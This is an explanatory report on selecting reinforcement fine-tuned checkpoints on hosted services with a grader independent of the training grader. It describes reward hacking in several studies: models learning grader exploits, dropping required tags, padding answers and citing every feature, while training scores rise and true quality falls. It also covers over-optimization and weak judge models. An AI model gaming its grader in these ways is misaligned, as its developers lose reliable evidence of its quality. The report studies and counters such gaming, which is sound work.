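# Selecting reinforcement fine-tuned checkpoints with a grader independent of the training grader

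## What a hosted fine-tuning service trains, scores and keeps

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a language model to a particular task. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores each answer numerically, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, teaches a model to imitate sample answers. RFT needs only a way to tell good answers from bad, though the grader often uses a reference answer to do this. Several cloud companies sell RFT as a hosted service and run the training on their own machines. During training, the service saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and someone must then choose which one to deploy.

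The training score is the average score a checkpoint gets from the training grader, which supplied the reward. It is the easiest evidence to get when choosing a checkpoint, because the service computes it anyway. An independent grader is any measure of quality that played no part in the reward, such as a different model, expert ratings or the outcomes of real tasks. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all report the training score by default, but a customer who wants an independent score has to arrange it.

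### The training loop

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is the fullest public account of the loop. In its running example, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer a security questionnaire about how the company protects data. For each question, the model must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation, both based on the company's written security policy. The customer uploads a training file of these questions with reference answers, and a second file of validation questions that the model never learns from.

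Training then repeats a short cycle. The service takes a batch of prompts, and the model writes several answers to each. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for hosted models, the customer can ask for between 2 and 16 answers per prompt, according to AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*. The grader scores every answer. The service then updates the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

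In the questionnaire, the reward is 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score. The label score is 1 if the label exactly matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. For the explanation score, a judge model (a language model that scores answers) compares the explanation with the policy and a reference explanation and returns a number between 0 and 1.

The policy does not mention whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit, so the right label for that question is "needs review". The model might write four answers. The judge's scores below are the ones OpenAI's grading prompt sets for these explanations, but the pairing with labels is illustrative.

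| Label | Explanation | Label score | Judge's score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | Encrypted at rest; transit needs confirming | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| needs review | Encrypted in transit and at rest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| yes | Encrypted in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| no | Not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

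Bedrock trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. GRPO compares each answer's score in the last column with the average for its group, usually after dividing by the spread of the scores. The answer in the second row contradicts its own label and asserts something the policy does not say, yet the update makes that answer more likely. The judge model cannot detect the contradiction because the grading prompt contains the explanation but not the label. The prompt also omits the question.

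If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, because no answer scores above the average. OpenAI therefore advises against RFT on tasks where the model always fails. The same problem also encourages customers to use graders that give partial credit. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a July 2026 post, recommends partial credit for training even on a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring. So a grader that works well for training may measure performance poorly, even if it makes no mistakes.

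### The kinds of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* lists the types of grader available. A string check compares the answer with a reference and returns 0 or 1. A text-similarity grader scores how close the answer's wording is to the reference. A judge model scores the answer using a prompt written by the customer, and a code grader runs the customer's own Python function, which returns a number. A multigrader combines several of these scores with an arithmetic formula, as in the questionnaire.

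Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents much the same set for Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. In guidance from April, Microsoft (2026) advises customers to start with string and code checks, which are cheaper and more reproducible, and to use judge models when the output is open-ended or needs partial credit on several criteria.

On Bedrock, customers can grade answers with custom code, meant for tasks with checkable answers, or with a judge model, meant for subjective tasks. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes both kinds of grader as Lambda functions, which are pieces of code that AWS runs on request. The function returns one overall score for each answer, along with any separate figures the customer wants to record.

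### What the services score and keep by default

The service periodically scores the current model on the validation prompts, and OpenAI reports the average as `valid_reward_mean`. This average is steadier than the training average because it covers the same prompts each time, while each training step draws a different batch. In a log OpenAI published from a real job, the average at step 10 of 20 was 0.42 on the training batch and 0.675 on validation. The token counts in the same log imply that the validation figure averages only twenty answers, compared with about five hundred for the training figure. That job may well have been a small demonstration, but customers should check how many answers the validation average covers in their own jobs.

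OpenAI saves a full checkpoint at each validation step and retains the three with the highest `valid_reward_mean`. Because this selection depends on the training grader's scores, a checkpoint with better answers but a lower score may be discarded before the customer has read any of its answers. The customer can also obtain a checkpoint by pausing the job. OpenAI then produces one at the current step, screens it for safety and makes it available like any other fine-tuned model. The customer can test it on separate prompts and then resume training. Anyone who wants checkpoints from across the whole run has to plan these pauses in advance.

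OpenAI also creates an evaluation run at every validation step. Each run gathers the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's outputs, which makes the answers easy to read but adds no new measurement. One default test does not use the customer's grader. OpenAI checks the finished model for 13 categories of harmful output and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. This safety test does not measure whether the answers about encryption are right.

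Foundry works in a similar way. It runs an automatic evaluation on the validation data at a regular interval of training steps, and Microsoft offers the results as an extra data point for deciding when to stop early. GinaLee (2025) explains in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning*, a Microsoft blog post, that Microsoft added the feature because customers could previously evaluate a run only after it had ended. By then, a badly chosen grader, or a model that had learned to game a grader, could have wasted much of the budget. The evaluations show prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint, and the grades again come from the training grader. Foundry also pauses any job that reaches $5,000 in training and grading costs. The customer can then deploy the most recent checkpoint or continue with no further limit, so the spending cap can determine which checkpoint is deployed.

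Bedrock monitors validation metrics and, by default, ends a job early when further training looks unlikely to improve them, according to AWS's best-practices post, which HKU SPACE reposted in full as *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS News Feed (2026), which lists the post under 8 April, gives the same default. The AWS post defines the validation reward as the training reward metric computed on held-out prompts.

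AWS's documentation is consistent with this account but doesn't give the exact rule. *Evaluate your RFT model* describes two graphs that appear when a customer uploads validation data, one of rewards and one of answer length. *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* lists training metrics that "reach convergence thresholds" as one sign of completion, and recommends using the live graphs to find a good stopping point. Neither document mentions a second grader. By default, Bedrock most likely decides when to stop using the customer's own reward function, applied to held-out prompts. AWS's list of RFT settings has no entry for early stopping, but customers can set how often validation runs, from every step to every 100 steps.

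Bedrock gives more access to intermediate checkpoints, at least for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* explains how to list a job's checkpoints and send prompts to any of them. Each checkpoint comes with its training step and validation metrics. A customer can compare checkpoints independently by collecting answers from several and having any person or program score them. Bedrock cannot resume a cancelled job.

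SageMaker AI, the AWS platform for building and training models, has a separate evaluation job. AWS's *RFT evaluation* includes a table for interpreting the average score from the customer's own reward function. AWS labels a score from 0.8 to 1.0 "Excellent" and lists the corresponding action as "Model ready for deployment". It adds that these are general guidelines and that customers should set their own thresholds.

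The caveat matters more than the table. AWS's July post includes a reward function for an aircraft-inspection task. The model must fill in six fields, and its reward is essentially the share it gets right. A model that always got five of the six right would average 0.83, which is in the "Excellent" band, but it would never complete an inspection correctly and would score zero under the benchmark's own all-or-nothing scoring.

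But the same evaluation job can also use a grader independent of the training grader. It runs whichever Lambda function the customer names and passes the results through unchanged, so the customer can choose a different function from the one that supplied the reward. The function can also return "Metric" values, which are only for reporting, alongside "Reward" values. Some SageMaker customers have needed a separate job to follow progress on held-out prompts, because HyperPod, SageMaker's service for large computing clusters, did not support validation data during training as of December 2025, according to AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*.

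### What the services advise about reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training score by exploiting the grader's errors or omissions instead of doing the task better. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS warn customers about it, but some of the checks they recommend use only the training grader.

Microsoft advises watching the reward curves for training and validation data, since a large divergence between them may be a sign of reward hacking. In its HyperPod guidance, AWS describes a similar pattern, in which training reward rises while validation reward falls, as overfitting, meaning that the model has learned peculiarities of the training prompts. Overfitting is the better name, because a trick that earns undeserved reward on any prompt raises both curves together.

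In its April guidance, Microsoft tells customers to inspect outputs throughout training and to suspect reward hacking when scores improve while visible quality gets worse. Its example is a software tool call that has the wrong meaning but still passes a pattern check. The suggested remedies include held-out prompts drawn from real use, partial credit for several aspects of the task, and an explicit requirement for critical intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. These remedies improve the prompts and the reward, but the check that is independent of the training grader is a person reading the outputs.

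In its *Graders* guide, OpenAI says to compare a model's results under the judge model with evaluations by human experts, since a model that has hacked the grader will do well with the judge and badly with the experts. The Bedrock post on HKU SPACE's site describes the same symptom, with training rewards climbing steadily while human evaluation scores stall or fall. Both companies leave it to the customer to collect human scores.

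AWS's July post is the most explicit of these sources. It covers multi-turn agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. AWS advises customers to build an external evaluation before they write the reward function, and to run both the untrained model and a much stronger one through it to see how well each does on the task. It calls relying on the training reward, or on any metric derived from it, an anti-pattern. AWS also acknowledges that its own managed evaluation job for these agents scores them with the agent's own reward function, so the job measures "held-out generalization, not independence from the reward".

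AWS learned this while training an agent on SOP-Bench, an Amazon benchmark of tasks that follow written business procedures. The benchmark reads a final answer only if a particular pair of tags encloses it, but the reward function also accepted a looser format, so the model learned to drop the tags. The reward rose while the external evaluation score fell. AWS also advises in the same post that a rising training reward beside a flat validation reward shows hacking. That rule would have missed this case, because a held-out score from the same reward function would not have revealed the problem.

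As a remedy, AWS proposes scoring the same outputs with a stricter scorer. The customer can do this in a managed evaluation job by pointing it at an agent whose reward is the independent metric. This is a fairly narrow kind of independence, because by default AWS wants the reward and the evaluation to follow the same scoring rule and differ only for a documented reason. A second implementation of the same rule will expose a carelessly written parser, but finding out that the rule omits something the customer cares about requires a standard from another source.

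### What customers can use in December 2026

OpenAI is leaving this market. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it limited access to those that had run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. RFT ends sooner in practice, because OpenAI offers it only on o4-mini and scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's Evals product, which holds the automatic evaluation runs, was due to become read-only on 31 October and to close on 30 November. On that timetable, an OpenAI customer in December can neither deploy an old o4-mini checkpoint nor look up its scores. The questionnaire example remains useful because Foundry adopted the same grader types and Bedrock accepts jobs through interfaces compatible with OpenAI's.

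OpenAI's dates apply only to its own platform. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed RFT as generally available for o4-mini and by invitation only for GPT-5. In April, Microsoft had expanded o4-mini training to 13 regions, with more to follow, and added three GPT-4.1 models as judges.

Amazon has been expanding the range of models that customers can train with reinforcement fine-tuning. Bedrock's service began with only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*). AWS announced support for open-weight models in February (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026), and by late August the service offered Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. SageMaker has a wider choice. In March, AWS added open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and gpt-oss families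 (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). It announced multi-turn training for agents on 3 June (*Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*, 2026), and in August it listed four models for that training, Nova Lite 2.0, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.6 27B.

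## Why the training grader cannot judge its own checkpoints

A training score is an estimate of how good a checkpoint is, and like any estimate it can be wrong. Let quality mean how well the checkpoint would do on the prompts it will meet in use, by the customer's own standard. Then

training score = quality + error

An error of the same size in every checkpoint's score leaves the order of the checkpoints unchanged, so a strict grader can still pick the best one. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between checkpoints. This can happen because the model overfitted to the training prompts, a checkpoint got lucky with the answers it sampled, or the model learned to hack the reward. Held-out prompts catch overfitting and using more prompts reduces the effect of luck, so only reward hacking requires a different grader.

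### Overfitting and luck

If every question about backups in the Copernicus training file had the answer "yes", the model could learn to reply "yes" whenever a question contains the word "backup". Its training score would rise, but it would lose points on new questions that have other answers. Validation prompts would reveal this even under the same grader, because the fault is in the choice of training prompts and the label check is correct on both sets of questions.

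A score averages a limited number of answers, so it depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest score favours lucky checkpoints. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose the true qualities of ten checkpoints and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best checkpoint would be 1.54 points better than the average one. The checkpoint with the highest score would score 2.18 points above average but be only 1.09 points better, so half of its apparent lead would be luck.

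Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general rule. For independent errors it reduces to

expected gain in quality = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of quality and e is the standard deviation of the error. The factor κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. Four times as many prompts would halve e and raise the gain in the example from 1.09 to 1.38 points. Selection gains less when checkpoints are saved close together, because they differ little in quality. If s is half a point and e is still one point, the customer gains 0.34 points out of a possible 0.77, while the winning checkpoint's score is 1.72 points above average.

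An independent score averaged over equally few answers would be about as noisy as the training grader's, so luck alone doesn't justify a second grader. If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so luck makes selecting by score less valuable but not harmful.

That last rule can fail when errors are very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a reward has heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, some models reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. The paper's measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, which does not cause this problem. A grader that can only return numbers between 0 and 1 also avoids it, but a customer's own function with no upper limit may not.

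### Exploits that work on new prompts

Validation prompts don't help with reward hacking because the same flawed grader scores both the training and validation sets. In the questionnaire, the answer that contradicts its own label would score 0.75 on a validation question, just as it would on a training question.

Training probably favours exploits of this general kind because they work on every prompt and so earn extra reward in every batch. An exploit that depends on a detail of a single prompt helps only when that prompt recurs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly argues that tracking what the grader rewards is a reliable way to get high reward under almost any reward function. It cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader became more common over a training run of OpenAI's o3.

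*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It trained models in an environment built for studying reward hacking, first on sample answers and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems from outside that environment. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behaviour. The rate rose most in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the worst model, from 4% before training to 41% after it. The exploits took a different form from those in the training environment, and reinforcement learning increased the carry-over in every model. Held-out prompts from the same task differ much less from the training prompts than a new benchmark does, so an exploit should carry over to them at least as easily.

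This is relevant to Microsoft's advice to treat diverging training and validation rewards as a possible sign of reward hacking, and to respond by improving the grader. The table shows how each kind of learning would affect the two rewards and an independent score on new prompts.

| What the model has learned | Training score | Validation score, same grader | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task better | Rises | Rises | Rises |
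| Peculiarities of the training prompts | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| An exploit that works only on training prompts | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| An exploit that works on any prompt | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |

Microsoft's advice catches exploits that depend on something found only in the training file, such as a quirk in how someone wrote the reference answers. But the training and validation reward curves also diverge when a model simply overfits, and then the customer needs more varied prompts or an earlier checkpoint, not a rewritten grader. A small validation set can also make the curves diverge by chance. This may have happened in OpenAI's sample log, where the validation reward was higher than the training reward, which neither overfitting nor hacking would explain. A divergence is worth investigating, but customers shouldn't be reassured by its absence,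 because the advice misses any exploit that works on new prompts.

The kind of reward hacking that Microsoft's test would miss does occur. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) scored checkpoints on held-out prompts with the training grader and with a panel of three stronger models. When the training grader was weak, its score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked around the middle of training. A service that ends a job when validation reward stops improving, as Bedrock appears to do by default, would have let this run continue past the panel's peak. When the training grader was strong, both scores peaked near the end.

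### How quality falls while the training score rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of over-optimization. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements needed to track quality during training, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a language model adapted to score answers. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy corresponds to the training grader and the gold model to the independent grader. During optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose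 at first and then fell.

One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and involves no training. The model wrote many answers, and the one that a small proxy scored highest was selected. Out of ten answers, this was "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is fallible too. Scores for a single question are erratic, and the rise and fall in the gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

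Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of how far training had moved a model, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer that the trained model writes has a ratio, its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and a value of 2.3 means that the model's answers are typically ten times as likely as before training. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers used its square root, d. In runs with no KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

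For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the formula

R = d(a − b log d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The derivative of R is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gold score peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and its value there is b × d. Beyond that point the derivative is negative, and each further step of training lowers the gold score.

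In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48. If training stops at d = 8, the gain is about 1.35, a quarter below the peak. At d = 12.2, the gain is zero. In every case, the formula gives zero gain at 2.72 times the distance of the peak, and so at roughly 2.72 times as many steps. Five checkpoints from this run would look like this.

| d | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
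|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

If the training score rises throughout, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score gives the one at d = 10, which has a gain of 0.79. An accurate independent grader would select the one at d = 4, which has a gain of 1.78. The result also depends on which checkpoints the service deletes. OpenAI's rule kept the three with the highest validation reward, which here would be those at d = 6, 8 and 10, so an independent grader could still select one with a gain of 1.70. If validation were more frequent, with a checkpoint at every half unit of d, the three kept would be those at d = 9, 9.5 and 10, and the best available gain would fall to 1.09.

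Customers can't use the formula to predict when to stop, because estimating a and b requires gold scores. The position of the peak is also very sensitive to b, moving from 4.48 to 10.3 if b is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so a better training grader delays and raises the peak. Larger language models did not over-optimize more than smaller ones against the same proxy. A KL penalty, a common safeguard, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

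Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so such noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. They think the main cause is that training moves the model's answers away from the kind the proxy was trained to score. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary ones, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

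The rise and fall is better established than the exact curve. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 more nats of useful training.

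All three papers study graders or objectives learned from preferences. A customer's code check or written grading prompt has different kinds of errors, so we should not expect the same constants to apply. A check that is exactly right might show no fall.

### Why an imperfect independent grader still helps

The independent grader also makes mistakes, but the model has less opportunity to adapt to them. During training, the training grader's scores repeatedly change the model's weights, so the model's behaviour comes to fit that grader. The independent grader may also mark thousands of answers, but its scores are used only to choose between finished checkpoints, not to update their weights.

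Information theory gives a rough idea of the size of this difference. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning absorbs about one bit of information from each scored answer. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each can therefore absorb up to 320,000 bits. Even OpenAI's sample job, with about 500 answers at each of 20 steps, could absorb about 10,000. Choosing among k checkpoints takes at most log₂ k bits from the independent grader, or about 3.3 bits for ten checkpoints. These are all upper limits, and much of what a model absorbs in training is real skill, but the ratio is at least in the thousands.

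Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this kind of counting into a limit on error. Suppose that each checkpoint's score has a normal error with standard deviation e and an average of zero. Choosing by the scores then inflates the winner's score, on average, by no more than

e × √(2I)

where I is the information, in nats, that the choice takes from the scores. With ten checkpoints the limit is 2.15e. The actual inflation is 1.54e if the checkpoints are equally good and the errors independent, and less if they differ in quality. The customer can shrink e by using more prompts. If I were 320,000 bits, the same formula would allow an inflation of more than 600e, which is no limit in practice.

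*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same case with simple probabilities. Suppose one model in ten is good, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If developers try candidates until one passes, the model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If they train models to pass and the test is easy to fool, bad models learn to pass too, and the chance stays at about 10%. The post concerns tests for misaligned AI, but the arithmetic applies to any measure of quality. A weak test helps much less. If one model in a hundred is good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being good.

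One commenter on the post objects that the candidates may not be independent. This objection applies strongly to checkpoints because they all come from one run. If the model learned an exploit before the service saved the first checkpoint, every checkpoint has that exploit. The independent grader can then only pick the least bad checkpoint, unless the customer includes the untrained model in the comparison.

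The argument also fails when the two graders share errors. The limit of 2.15e covers only the error that choosing a checkpoint adds, and it assumes that the independent grader was not already biased towards any checkpoint. If both graders overrate long answers, and training has made the answers longer, the independent grader will overrate later checkpoints more than earlier ones, and using more prompts won't remove that bias. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that even their panel, with models from three developers, may share some failures with the training graders. The independent grader therefore has to make different mistakes from the training grader, and a different name or developer does not guarantee that.

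Repeated use of the independent grader weakens the argument more gradually. Each time a customer looks at the independent scores, changes the settings, trains again and chooses again, the choice takes up to another log k nats. After ten rounds with ten checkpoints each, the total can reach 23 nats, and the limit on inflation rises from 2.15e to 6.8e. Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. By the end, the score on those items exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

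That experiment involved only scores. A customer who revises the training grader to match the independent grader's written comments passes on far more than log k nats of information. The next run then trains against many of the independent grader's standards, including its mistakes, so the customer needs a new grader to judge the result.

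## How far the two scores drift apart in practice

The proxy-gold gap is the gain in training score minus the gain in independent score. If the training score rises by 30 points and the independent score by 10, the gap is 20 points. In experiments published in 2026, the gap ranged from almost nothing to nearly 70 points. Much of that variation came from differences in how easily the training grader could be fooled.

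### Weak and strong graders with the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in two runs on medical questions and two on science questions. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training grader marked as met.

Each subject had two training runs with identical settings except for the grader. One used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a cross-family panel, made up of judge models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), scored answers to 300 held-out questions. The panel used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training grader, so any difference in score came from how the models applied the criteria.

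Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked hacking with an exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it at one checkpoint but did not accept it at the checkpoint before. Then

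exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate covers only what changed since the previous checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the training score was false. The model's answers also vary by chance between checkpoints, and a generous grader will wrongly credit some of that variation. This probably explains why the rate was already high at the first measurement, and it makes a rise in the rate a better sign of hacking than its level. The researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started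 near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so training a larger model did not avoid the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain all 53,447 wrong credits and a smaller model sort the explanations. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a Copernicus rubric required an answer to mention the encryption of stored data and to flag encryption in transit for confirmation, a grader with this weakness would accept an answer that mentioned only stored data. In 35% of cases, the grader credited something the answer merely implied, or accepted a claim without the supporting reason that the criterion required. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge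 model may well have the same weaknesses.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the variation in the rates between runs is unknown. Their panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared each model with human experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the panel's members scored from 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the apparent exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the panel's error. The panel also applied the same rubric as the training grader. When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they mostly preferred the untrained model, even to the one trained under the strong medical grader.

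### What taking the last checkpoint costs

The gap between the two scores can be wide even when the last checkpoint is nearly as good as the best one. If a model keeps the useful content of its answers and adds worthless material that the training grader rewards, the training score rises while quality stays level. Choosing the last checkpoint gives a worse model only if quality has fallen since its peak.

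In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, anyone choosing by training score would have deployed a model from the very end of training. The researchers also tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, using GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. For the model trained with the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The researchers describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the scores they list. For the model trained with the strong grader, the score peaked at 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

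Choosing the best checkpoint of the weak-grader run would have recovered about 1.5 points, and using the better training grader would have added another 2.7. The panel's scores fell only slightly. Across the three model sizes trained under GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best checkpoint's panel score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues measured larger losses in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, to score answers to questions from other benchmarks. The medical questions came from the hard portion of HealthBench, and the 368 science questions came from ResearchQA. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the runs with ordinary training.

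| Subject and model size | Best score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400–600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 |

The best score in each row is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so the differences are slightly too large. But noise can't explain a drop of 17 points, and the 8B science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Overfitting to the training questions can't explain the divergence either, because GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test answers kept rising. In the 8B medical run, GPT-4o-mini's score went from 29 points above Sonnet's to 44 points above it.

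By step 600 of that run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 88% of criteria and Sonnet 49%. GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Sonnet rejected in 41.5% of all cases, and the reverse happened in only 2.5%. The late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer also hit the length limit, which may explain part of the steep fall there.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the 8B science model's late average from 50.4 to 57.4. Choosing the best checkpoint from the ordinary run, which scored 67.5, would have gained more than twice as much. Dropout mainly slowed the decline, and its best checkpoint scored only slightly higher, at 69.8. A customer could use both dropout and checkpoint selection,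 but almost every setting was run only once, so small differences in these scores mean little.

### Tasks with a known right answer

The independent scores in the runs above came from other language models, whose own errors might have grown during training. Two studies avoid this problem by using tasks that a program can grade.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program considers ten features of the request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which ones settle each decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. Explanations lose points for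 excessive length or the wrong decision.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact score as the reward, then repeated the training with various flawed graders. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always passes that check, and the model learned to cite more of them. The number cited rose from about six to 7.5 in one run and from five to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the flawed grader gave the final model 0.940 on 96 held-out cases, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score averaged 0.871. A grader that measured recall but not precision had a similar effect, and gave its final model 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

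Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, using two models and several training settings. The flawed grader overrated the answers in every configuration, by between 0.14 and 0.31. The damage, measured against a model trained on the exact score, varied much more. It was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten new runs and averaged 0.218 in the original ones. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference and none accounted for it, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not any particular size.

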